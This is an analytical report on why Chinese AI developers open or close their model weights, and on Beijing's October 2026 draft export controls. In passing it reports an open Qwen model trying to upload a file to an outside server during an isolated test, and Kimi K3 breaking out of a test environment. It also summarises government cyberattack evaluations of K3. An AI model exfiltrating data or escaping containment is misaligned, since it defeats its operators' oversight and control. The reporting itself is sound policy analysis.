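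Wu has argued that developers who start with a free Qwen model often become Alibaba cloud customers. According to AI Central, he described models on people's own devices and models in the cloud as complementary, because developers who start on their own machines later need cloud computing for the finished product. By January 2026, outside developers had made 113,000 variations of Qwen models, and Alibaba Cloud's revenue from AI products was growing at triple-digit rates. These figures are consistent with Wu's argument but don't prove it, since demand for AI was rising at every large cloud company, including those that released few open models.

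Wu's argument works best for small models. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8-27B can run on consumer hardware, or on a laptop once compressed, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Someone who runs a model on a laptop probably wouldn't have rented a server for it, so Alibaba loses little business by publishing it. But Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. Few organisations other than cloud companies can run it at full capacity, so the main businesses able to profit from its weights are Alibaba's competitors.

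Alibaba returned to this division with Qwen4. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November with closed weights and said smaller versions would follow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is suited to local use because only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time. Alibaba released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use, according to TechNode's December report, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

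Alibaba keeps its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, closed but charges little for it, at 1.50 dollars per million input tokens and 4.50 dollars per million output tokens. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that, on Alibaba's own test, lower prices and more efficient token use cut the average cost of a task by about 58% compared with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba seems to be trying to bring as much traffic as possible to its cloud, where other sales can make up for the model's low price.

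### ByteDance and Doubao

ByteDance sells its Doubao models to businesses through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, and offers them to consumers in the Doubao app, one of the most widely used chatbots in China. It keeps the main Doubao models and its best image and video generators closed.

ByteDance does publish smaller models. In August 2025 its research team released Seed-OSS, a language model with 36 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. It has also published UI-TARS, a series of models that use images of the screen to control a computer's mouse and keyboard. These releases let ByteDance's researchers build a reputation among other developers without giving away the model behind the company's main product.

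ByteDance most likely keeps Doubao closed for business reasons. Unlike Zhipu, it did not need open weights to become known. It already reaches hundreds of millions of people in China through Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and can advertise Doubao to them. Most consumers don't choose a model by its licence. If ByteDance released its flagship model's weights, the release would mainly let Tencent or Alibaba offer the same model in a competing app in China.

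ByteDance would gain more from open weights abroad, where businesses may distrust its API as much as Zhipu's. But TikTok has already given it years of trouble with American politicians, and a powerful downloadable model could add to that. ByteDance may also expect most of its AI income to come from China.

A company's market position seems to influence its release policy more than its size does. Baidu has a search engine, a cloud business and a chatbot, yet it turned to open release in 2025. It had been losing attention to younger rivals, so it stood to gain from publicity, while ByteDance already had a popular product to protect.

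### Licences that share revenue

Until 2026 Alibaba earned money from its open models mostly when customers ran them on its cloud. Companies that ran the same models in their own data centres usually paid nothing. In July 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a licence that requires some large companies to share their revenue. On 7 August the business news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported that Alibaba planned to do the same (*开源AI“免费午餐”结束？*, 2026).

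| | Apache 2.0, as for Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a service | Companies that run a "model as a service" or "AI work assistant" business |
| When they need it | Never | Annual sales above $20 million | Aggregate revenue above $50 million in any 12 consecutive months |
| What they pay | Nothing | Up to 30% of revenue | Terms of the separate licence |

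Hosting companies and sellers of large AI products pay the fees. Open Source For You's *Alibaba To Introduce Revenue Sharing For Qwen 3.8-Max Open Weights* reported before the release that researchers, individual developers and small users would not have to pay. If "aggregate revenue" means everything a business earns, a large American cloud company would pass Alibaba's threshold before it served any requests. If it means only income from the AI service, the company could build a sizeable business before passing the threshold.

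Such a licence can change whether openness pays. In the invented example given earlier for DeepSeek and Zhipu, the famous start-up earned 10 million dollars a month with a closed model and 6 million with an open one, while other hosts took in 30 million dollars a month in sales from the open model. If they all paid the start-up 30% of those sales, it would receive another 9 million dollars and earn 15 million in total. A share of about 13% would match its earnings from the closed model.

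In practice a developer would collect less. Some hosts would be too small to owe anything, and others would raise their prices or promote a rival model with no license fee, such as one of DeepSeek's. The developer can at least identify the hosts that matter most, because they have to advertise the model to sell it.

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are still open-weight models, but they are not open source, because large hosts must ask permission to use them. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

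The licence also affects competition between China and the United States. An American cloud company needs Alibaba's agreement to offer Qwen3.8-Max on a large scale, and Alibaba could refuse. No ministry is on record as having asked Alibaba to refuse, but one could, which would give the state some influence over the largest lawful foreign hosts even after the weights are public.

### Signals from Beijing

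Alibaba promised to open Qwen 3.8 two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, which The Strategist describes as the likely reason. The promise also came three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents the release as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot. Both explanations may be right, since a company with a commercial reason to open a model could have timed the announcement to please the leadership as well.

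Alibaba's decision in November helps separate the two. The company closed its next flagship model four months after the speech, while Xi's encouragement of open source still stood, and there was no known official objection. If the speech had been an order, Alibaba would have been taking a serious risk, especially after its treatment in the 2020 crackdown.

Alibaba may instead have closed Qwen4-Max because officials had become more cautious. MOFCOM had already met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limits on advanced models, and export registration began a month before the launch. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November under the same rules, and Qwen4-Max was not clearly the more dangerous model. Alibaba said it beat K3.1 Pro on coding, but it scored 48.5 to Kimi's 67.2 on one test of command-line work (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).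 Officials might still treat the two companies differently, and Alibaba might follow an informal hint that Moonshot would ignore, because it has far more business for a regulator to damage.

Safety could also have influenced the decision. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Stan reports that Alibaba then removed training data meant to make Qwen4-Max better at cyberattacks and trained the model to refuse to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Alibaba could have taken both steps and still published the weights, so revenue remains the simpler explanation for keeping them closed.

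ByteDance's record is harder to reconcile with an order from Beijing to publish weights, because it has kept Doubao closed for years and remains one of the country's leading AI companies. Official language leaves room for closed models. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference described an open-source ecosystem as important for inclusive development, but it also included a call for governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. In the Party newspaper People's Daily in May 2025, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had described open and closed models as "two legs" on which the industry should walk.

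These closed models are still consistent with a weaker version of the central strategy explanation. If the leadership wants Chinese models to spread abroad, it needs enough good open models, but not one from every company. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were supplying them while Alibaba and ByteDance sold closed ones, so officials could tolerate both policies and still care about the overall result. Their preference would be easier to see if all the leading developers tried to close their flagship models at about the same time.

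## Kimi K3: why officials allowed a highly capable release

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave officials eleven days to stop it. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that MOFCOM had met leading AI companies earlier that month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Moonshot still published the weights on schedule.

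### Eleven days in July

K3 was close to the best American models when it appeared. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Moonshot charged 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens, so K3 was not a cheap substitute for American models, as R1 had been.

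Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by Chinese technology policy specialists, describes the launch as "seemingly coordinated" with the event. Moonshot may have planned the date with officials, but it also had a booth at the conference, which gave it an obvious reason to launch just before the opening. On 18 July the Beijing Municipal Government promoted K3 as the world's largest open-source model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

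Scientific American reported that within days Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions. The shortage gave Moonshot a strong commercial reason to keep its promise and let other companies host K3.

Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights to Hugging Face on 27 July with a detailed technical report (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The same day, China's Ministry of Commerce defended the industry against American accusations that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling American models. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry denied that Chinese companies had done this, while arguing that distillation was common in both China and the United States.

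### What officials knew and what they approved

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote on 17 July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. The public record supports "allowed" only in the sense that nobody stopped the release. The city's article and MOFCOM's statement show that officials knew about K3, but there is no public evidence that any agency tested the weights or approved the upload. A CAC filing for Moonshot's chatbot would not count as approval of the weights.

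Webster reasons that officials did not see K3 as an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped the release and did not. That is probably right about the leadership as a whole but less certain for any one ministry, because an official who opposed the release could have lost the argument or still been arguing against it on 27 July.

The timing also made it awkward to stop K3's release. Officials would have had to make Moonshot break a public promise ten days after Xi praised open source, while Washington was threatening sanctions over the same model. An official with doubts might have preferred to wait and restrict the next model. No report shows anyone in Beijing reasoning this way, but it would explain why MOFCOM discussed limits at the start of July and defended Moonshot at the end of the month.

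### The UK–US cyber tests

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were uploaded (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model progresses from crashing V8 towards arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

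The American average on ExploitBench in the table comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model, was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws on which it achieved arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
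| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was well behind the leading American models but clearly ahead of any model people could already download. Its one complete attack in testing shows that it can sometimes compromise a small, weakly defended network without human help once it has initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how K3 was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is less precise than their estimates for other models.

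K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For a criminal without special access, the practical difference between K3 and an American model was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores. In August, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the security company Frontier Security had seen K3 break out of a test environment.

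Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was much closer to the American ones. Announced in October, it is K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

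Moonshot had tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related material from its training, a change it announced a week after China proposed new export controls. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3.

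These results make the July assessment less reassuring. It covered K3 as Moonshot first trained it, and three months later Moonshot had trained the same model to be much better at attacks. Few outsiders could afford that much training, but anyone who downloaded K3 in July can keep trying to improve it.

### What Xi said about openness and control

Xi's speech came between the announcement and the upload, so many people read it as a verdict on models like K3. The English version issued by Xinhua, the state news agency, has four main points (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). The sentence on open source comes in the first, on openness and innovation, where Xi called on countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The sentences that follow are about spreading AI through industry. He did not mention model weights or say that companies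 should publish their strongest models.

His second point was that AI must be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse. These measures are hard to apply to downloaded weights. But in the same paragraph he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was probably targeting American export controls, but a Chinese company could use the same argument against restrictions at home. Near the end he called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control".

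Observers gave these passages different weight. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026), a report on the conference, presents Beijing's message as being about open source and "inclusive AI". Foreign governments were an important part of the audience, and free Chinese models were an attractive offer to countries that can't afford American ones. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and announced a new international AI organisation.

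Specialists who follow Chinese regulation paid more attention to the warnings. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in DigiChina's forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other subjects. She thinks Beijing is taking it more seriously as Chinese models approach the frontier, though she leaves open whether it will act. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found no earlier case of Xi mentioning loss of control over AI specifically. She cautions that "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal used human control in a wider sense, including the preservation of human judgement and power. Xi's warning may therefore have little to do with fear of an AI system escaping its operators'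 control.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China combined the two readings. She thought the speech showed that China was not ready to give up open source, because its popular models could make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But she also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Moonshot released K3 ten days after the speech, and the government proposed export controls in October. Her reading fits these events better than either extreme does, though it is broad enough to fit many other outcomes.

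### Why no risk had yet led to a ban

Webster proposes four reasons why no danger had yet led Beijing to stop open releases. He based them on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, so they are informed guesses about official thinking.

Political dissent is the easiest danger to dismiss in K3's case. Webster thinks officials trust their existing surveillance of Chinese platforms. Even someone who doubts those controls has little reason to worry about K3, because its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far too much for an ordinary computer to run properly.

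Cyberattacks are a more serious possible threat. Webster argues that China was already very vulnerable to foreign states such as the United States, so an open model changes the form of that threat more than its size. He adds that a model is dangerous only when someone has the skill, computing power and motive to use it. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, a team of experts was operating it with the company's resources. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use such models on a scale that threatens China's security, while the United States has that power but already has stronger models.

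These arguments are more convincing for foreign governments than for criminals. K3 completed its full attack in the UK–US test without an expert guiding it, and an attacker can rent computing power instead of buying it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt on the institute's simulated network cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, at Zhipu's listed price. A hosting company might notice and suspend the account, but a gang could use its own machines. Webster accepts that an attack might damage China's reputation as well as its systems, and compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid.

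Webster asked in August whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had at first restricted to trusted organisations. In July, Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had told Shen (2026) that China might find such models too dangerous to release. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, provides a partial test. It matched Claude Mythos 5, a later model in that series, on AISI's new networks, so high cyber ability was evidently not enough to cause a ban. But AISI published this finding a month after the release, so officials may not have known how capable the model was. Moonshot's own restrictions may also have reassured them.

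A demonstration that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon might alarm leaders more. Webster points out that they could still respond without banning open weights, by having companies remove dangerous information from the training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals are the weaker measure. The American institute CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and that people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards.

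Removing the information is a stronger measure, but Moonshot's experience with cyber data suggests that much of the ability may remain. Removal could work better for biology, since hacking draws on general coding skills that a model needs to be useful. The UK–US assessment of K3 covered only cyberattacks, so it provides no evidence on biological or chemical risk.

Some Chinese scholars already want to ban such releases. Cheung and Wang report that Huang Li, whose research is part of a project backed by the National Social Science Fund, proposes a list of models that companies may not publish. It would include models whose weights could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. The rule on system flaws could have kept K3 off Hugging Face, depending on how officials defined it.

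Webster's last reason is that Chinese companies trail American ones by about six months. If a new level of ability causes a disaster, Americans will probably experience it first, and Beijing can then block the next Chinese release or require changes to it. This fits K3 well, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a large jump in cyber ability in April, giving Chinese officials three months to watch what happened before K3, a weaker model, appeared.

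The delay offers less protection than it seems to, however. In July AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest the gap has stayed roughly the same since. American companies also monitor their customers and can withdraw a model, so a few months without incident with a closed model is weak evidence about what people will do with an open one. Officials can also act on a warning from closed models only before the open weights are uploaded.

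### Running models offline

Webster mostly explains why officials might tolerate the risks of open weights. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights also make China more secure. A government office, bank or military unit that has the weights can run the model on computers with no internet connection. It can test the model and train it further on classified data, and no supplier can see that data or switch the model off.

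A foreign closed model would give none of these protections. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite, compare it with a Chinese company's closed model, which would keep data in the country and within regulators' reach, though the company could still cut off the service. On this view, open weights provide security because users don't need anyone's continued permission. Gu Lingyun, an academic in Beijing, described open weights at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but also worried that nobody can recall them.

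The argument better explains why the Chinese state would want the weights than why it would let everyone else have them. Moonshot could give the army or a state bank a private copy of K3 under contract without publishing the weights. Publication does make access easier for thousands of smaller institutions, which can download a model without negotiating with its developer, and outside researchers may find faults that the developer missed. But foreign intelligence agencies can also download the weights and look for weaknesses in a model that Chinese offices use.

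Beijing could keep most of the security benefit by making weights available only inside China. Cheung and Wang think officials are moving towards a tiered system in which developers could still publish basic models freely, more capable models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would be available only inside China.

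## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, less than twelve weeks after Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding China's most capable AI models to the export catalogue. The draft would require a company to get a licence before sending such a model abroad. Applications to publish the weights for everyone would be approved almost immediately, but officials would review, and could refuse, an application to install the same model on one foreign customer's computers.

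### Scholars' proposals

Legal scholars had argued for tiered rules before any ministry proposed them. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. As Cheung and Wang describe the scheme, developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only need to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only in a limited way within a strictly controlled group.

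Chen sorts technologies by strategic importance, while Huang Li's proposed list of models that companies may not publish is based on the harm a model could do, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. A small model trained on chemistry papers might therefore belong on Huang's list without being strategically important enough for Chen's upper tiers. A huge model with no dangerous knowledge would need a security assessment under Chen's scheme but would not be on Huang's list.

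Other proposals aimed to avoid discouraging developers. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a group that wrote a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an expert draft meant as a reference for future legislation. Its 2024 version would reduce or remove the legal liability of people who release AI free and open source if they meet certain safety conditions. Zhou has also argued for tiered regulation. The two ideas are compatible, since the tiers would determine which models' weights can be released and the liability rules would cover any harm that follows.

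Cheung and Wang think tiered governance was gaining official support by the summer, partly because a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained it to a general audience in late July. The October draft resembles Chen's scheme in having free, licensed and prohibited tiers. But the export catalogue already had prohibited and restricted classes long before the roundtable, so MOFCOM could have drafted these tiers without Chen's proposal.

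### MOFCOM's meetings with companies

Reuters revealed the talks with companies in early July. Its report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. MOFCOM had led several meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and officials from the state planning commission also attended. Two of the sources said the meetings covered limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open.

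One source said officials also discussed two harsher ideas: making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. The scope of the limits was still undecided, and two sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

Officials had two main worries, which called for different rules. One arose from the case of Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for at least 2 billion dollars. The planning commission ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine, argues that the case did much to turn improvised intervention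 into a standing rule. With a detailed catalogue, founders would know before moving abroad which technology they needed permission to take with them.

Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese authorities also feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against China. Controls on Chinese exports cannot stop anyone from using an American model to find flaws in Chinese software, but officials also saw from Mythos what others might soon be able to do with a Chinese model.

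The consultation continued after Moonshot announced K3. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that regulators led by MOFCOM were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls on advanced technology, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators such controls could slow innovation and limit the use of Chinese models abroad.

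MOFCOM could use an existing law. The law firm Han Kun's *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026) explains that China controls technology exports through two parallel systems. One covers dual-use items, which are goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The other is the export catalogue, which is based on foreign trade law and can cover purely commercial technology. By choosing the catalogue, MOFCOM avoided having to show that a chatbot model had a military use.

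### What the draft would control

In Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry propose adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited from export, and the other 26 would be restricted, meaning that exporters would need a licence. An annex sets out the technical details.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
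|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
| Large models in general | | Core technology of models that cross any one of three thresholds |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that cross performance thresholds |
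| Computer security | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Hardware | | Design of advanced AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are classes in China's data security rules, with core data the more sensitive. These classes apply to models of any size, so a small medical model could need a licence if its developer had trained it on hospital records that count as important data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an industry researcher who says that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted. "Core" and "important" here describe the training data, not the model's capability. A company could export the country's strongest model, with a licence, if it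 had trained the model on neither class of data and no other ban applied.

Under the draft, an agent planning system would need an export licence if it could break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the individual steps. So would a system that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, or one that works with at least 200 outside tools, if it also meets accuracy targets. 南风窗 expects that some agent products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could be covered by these rules if the companies transferred the underlying technology abroad.

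The ministry gave its reasons in answers to reporters, published by 凤凰网. Its spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would endanger everyone if it reached hostile groups. The spokesperson also said the policy was meant to encourage open source, and denied that it was aimed at any country.

The draft is less strict on computer security than Huang Li's proposal, because it would restrict AI-assisted flaw discovery rather than prohibit it. It is unclear when a general model would count as prohibited malicious-code technology. If officials applied the ban to any model that can write an attack program, almost no leading coding model could be exported from China, but they more likely mean tools built for that purpose.

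### The three thresholds for large models

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a short guide that goes through the annex item by item, confirms the figures in Chinese press reports. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
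- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model can cross one of the first two thresholds without crossing the other, because many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. Suppose a hypothetical model has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them for each token and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion), about a seventh of the 10²⁶ threshold, but it would still need a licence because of its size. To reach the operations threshold, it would have to be trained on about 280 trillion tokens.

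The magazine 南风窗 lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 as models over the size limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit, but the magazine considers it one of the world's top ten models, which would be enough for the draft controls to cover it.

The ranking condition is the hardest to apply. K3.1 Pro ranks eleventh on Artificial Analysis's index, which would put it just outside the condition, but it might meet the condition under another ranking. A model that ranks ninth in October might also no longer meet the condition in March, without having changed, because newer models had overtaken it. This suits a policy of protecting China's current lead, since older technology drops out of the controls automatically, but it is less suitable for preventing misuse, because a model does not become safer when newer ones outperform it.

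None of the three thresholds measures what harm a model can do. For example, the draft would put K3 and K3.1 Pro in the same class, although K3.1 Pro is much better at cyberattacks. But companies can check a parameter count without asking an official. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the CCTV account that had earlier explained tiered governance, presents this as a main benefit, because companies would no longer have to guess what regulators want.

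An American rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, also used the figure of 10²⁶ operations. It would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before companies had to comply. MOFCOM says it drew on international practice, and the similarity suggests that its officials had studied the American text.

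### What the draft would leave free

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Pro all exceed a threshold on 南风窗's reading, but their developers have published the weights, so a foreign company could keep using them without anyone in China applying for a licence. The exclusion would not apply to Baidu's Ernie 5.0, which is closed.

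The controls would cover new open releases, but these would qualify for an automatic licence. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between models that companies have already opened and those they open later. The ministry describes the process as *jibao jichu*, roughly "report it and it can go". Automatic licences would also be available for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chip production at foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

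The controls would not cover online access either. A company could sell a restricted model abroad through an API, a website, an app or subscription software, and could put a lightweight version on a customer's device. The ministry's test is whether the restricted technology itself leaves China. A chatbot in Hangzhou can answer a question from someone in Brazil without the model leaving the country.

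According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), this distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of technology transfers. It particularly suits companies with closed flagship models, such as Alibaba, which can sell Qwen4-Max to foreign businesses through its API without an export licence, whatever the model's size.

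### The duty to register

The thresholds and licences exist only in the draft, but one requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a listed technology must first record the export in a MOFCOM online system, whether the export is new or already under way.

According to China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license a Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. MOFCOM can also require registration in other situations by issuing a notice. The company gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

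This form is designed for contracts, but a company that publishes weights on Hugging Face has no single recipient or destination, and usually charges nothing. The announcement also does not list open release among the situations that require registration. The closest listed situation is licensing for use abroad, since an open licence gives permission to everyone, including foreigners.

DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently read it that way. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) cited a Yuyuan Tantian report that both companies had registered, then released models openly and licensed them overseas. The report did not name the models. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, according to Token Runner. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that the registration covered some of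 MiniMax's recent models and some it had yet to release.

AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), another Reuters report, says that the two companies had won state approval. This is a stronger claim than the Chinese account makes, which is only that they had completed the registration formalities. Registration creates a record and is not a licence, and nothing in the announcement suggests that an official tests the model before the company may proceed. State media would hardly have celebrated the two companies if MOFCOM had objected to their plans, but the absence of an objection is weaker than approval, and neither company can cite it as a judgement that its models are safe.

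Yuyuan Tantian had a reason to present the news as favourably as possible, because it was answering a rumour that China was about to stop AI exports. In a second post, it said that foreign users were urging other Chinese developers to follow. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage told 财联社 that some foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure of the legal risks of Chinese models, and that a working procedure would reassure them. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said small companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were.

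Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro, a model well above the proposed size threshold, after the duty took effect.

### One model and three ways to sell it

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The company used no core or important data and did not design the model for hacking. A bank in Frankfurt wants to use it.

If the company publishes the weights, it is currently supposed to register before uploading them. Under the draft, it would apply for a licence and receive one almost immediately. The bank could then download the file like anyone else. Once the weights were public, the model would fall under the exclusion for technology in the public domain, so the company could probably help the bank install it without another licence.

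The bank might instead want a private copy of a closed model on its own servers. Today the company would have to register the deal and name the bank. Under the draft it would need an ordinary export licence, which MOFCOM could refuse. If the company trained a special version for the bank, that version would need a licence if it still met a threshold, even if the original model was public.

The bank could also send its questions to the company's API. If the servers are in China, no licence or registration is required, because the model stays in China. If the company runs the service from its own data centre in Singapore to make it faster, it has moved the model abroad, but the draft would give it an automatic licence. The ministry's examples do not settle what happens if the company rents the servers from Amazon instead.

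| Route | Now | Under the draft | Could officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Register first | Automatic licence | Not in ordinary use of the automatic procedure |
| Install a closed model on the bank's servers | Register first | Ordinary licence | Yes |
| API from servers in China | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| API from the company's own servers abroad | Unclear | Automatic licence | Not in ordinary use of the automatic procedure |

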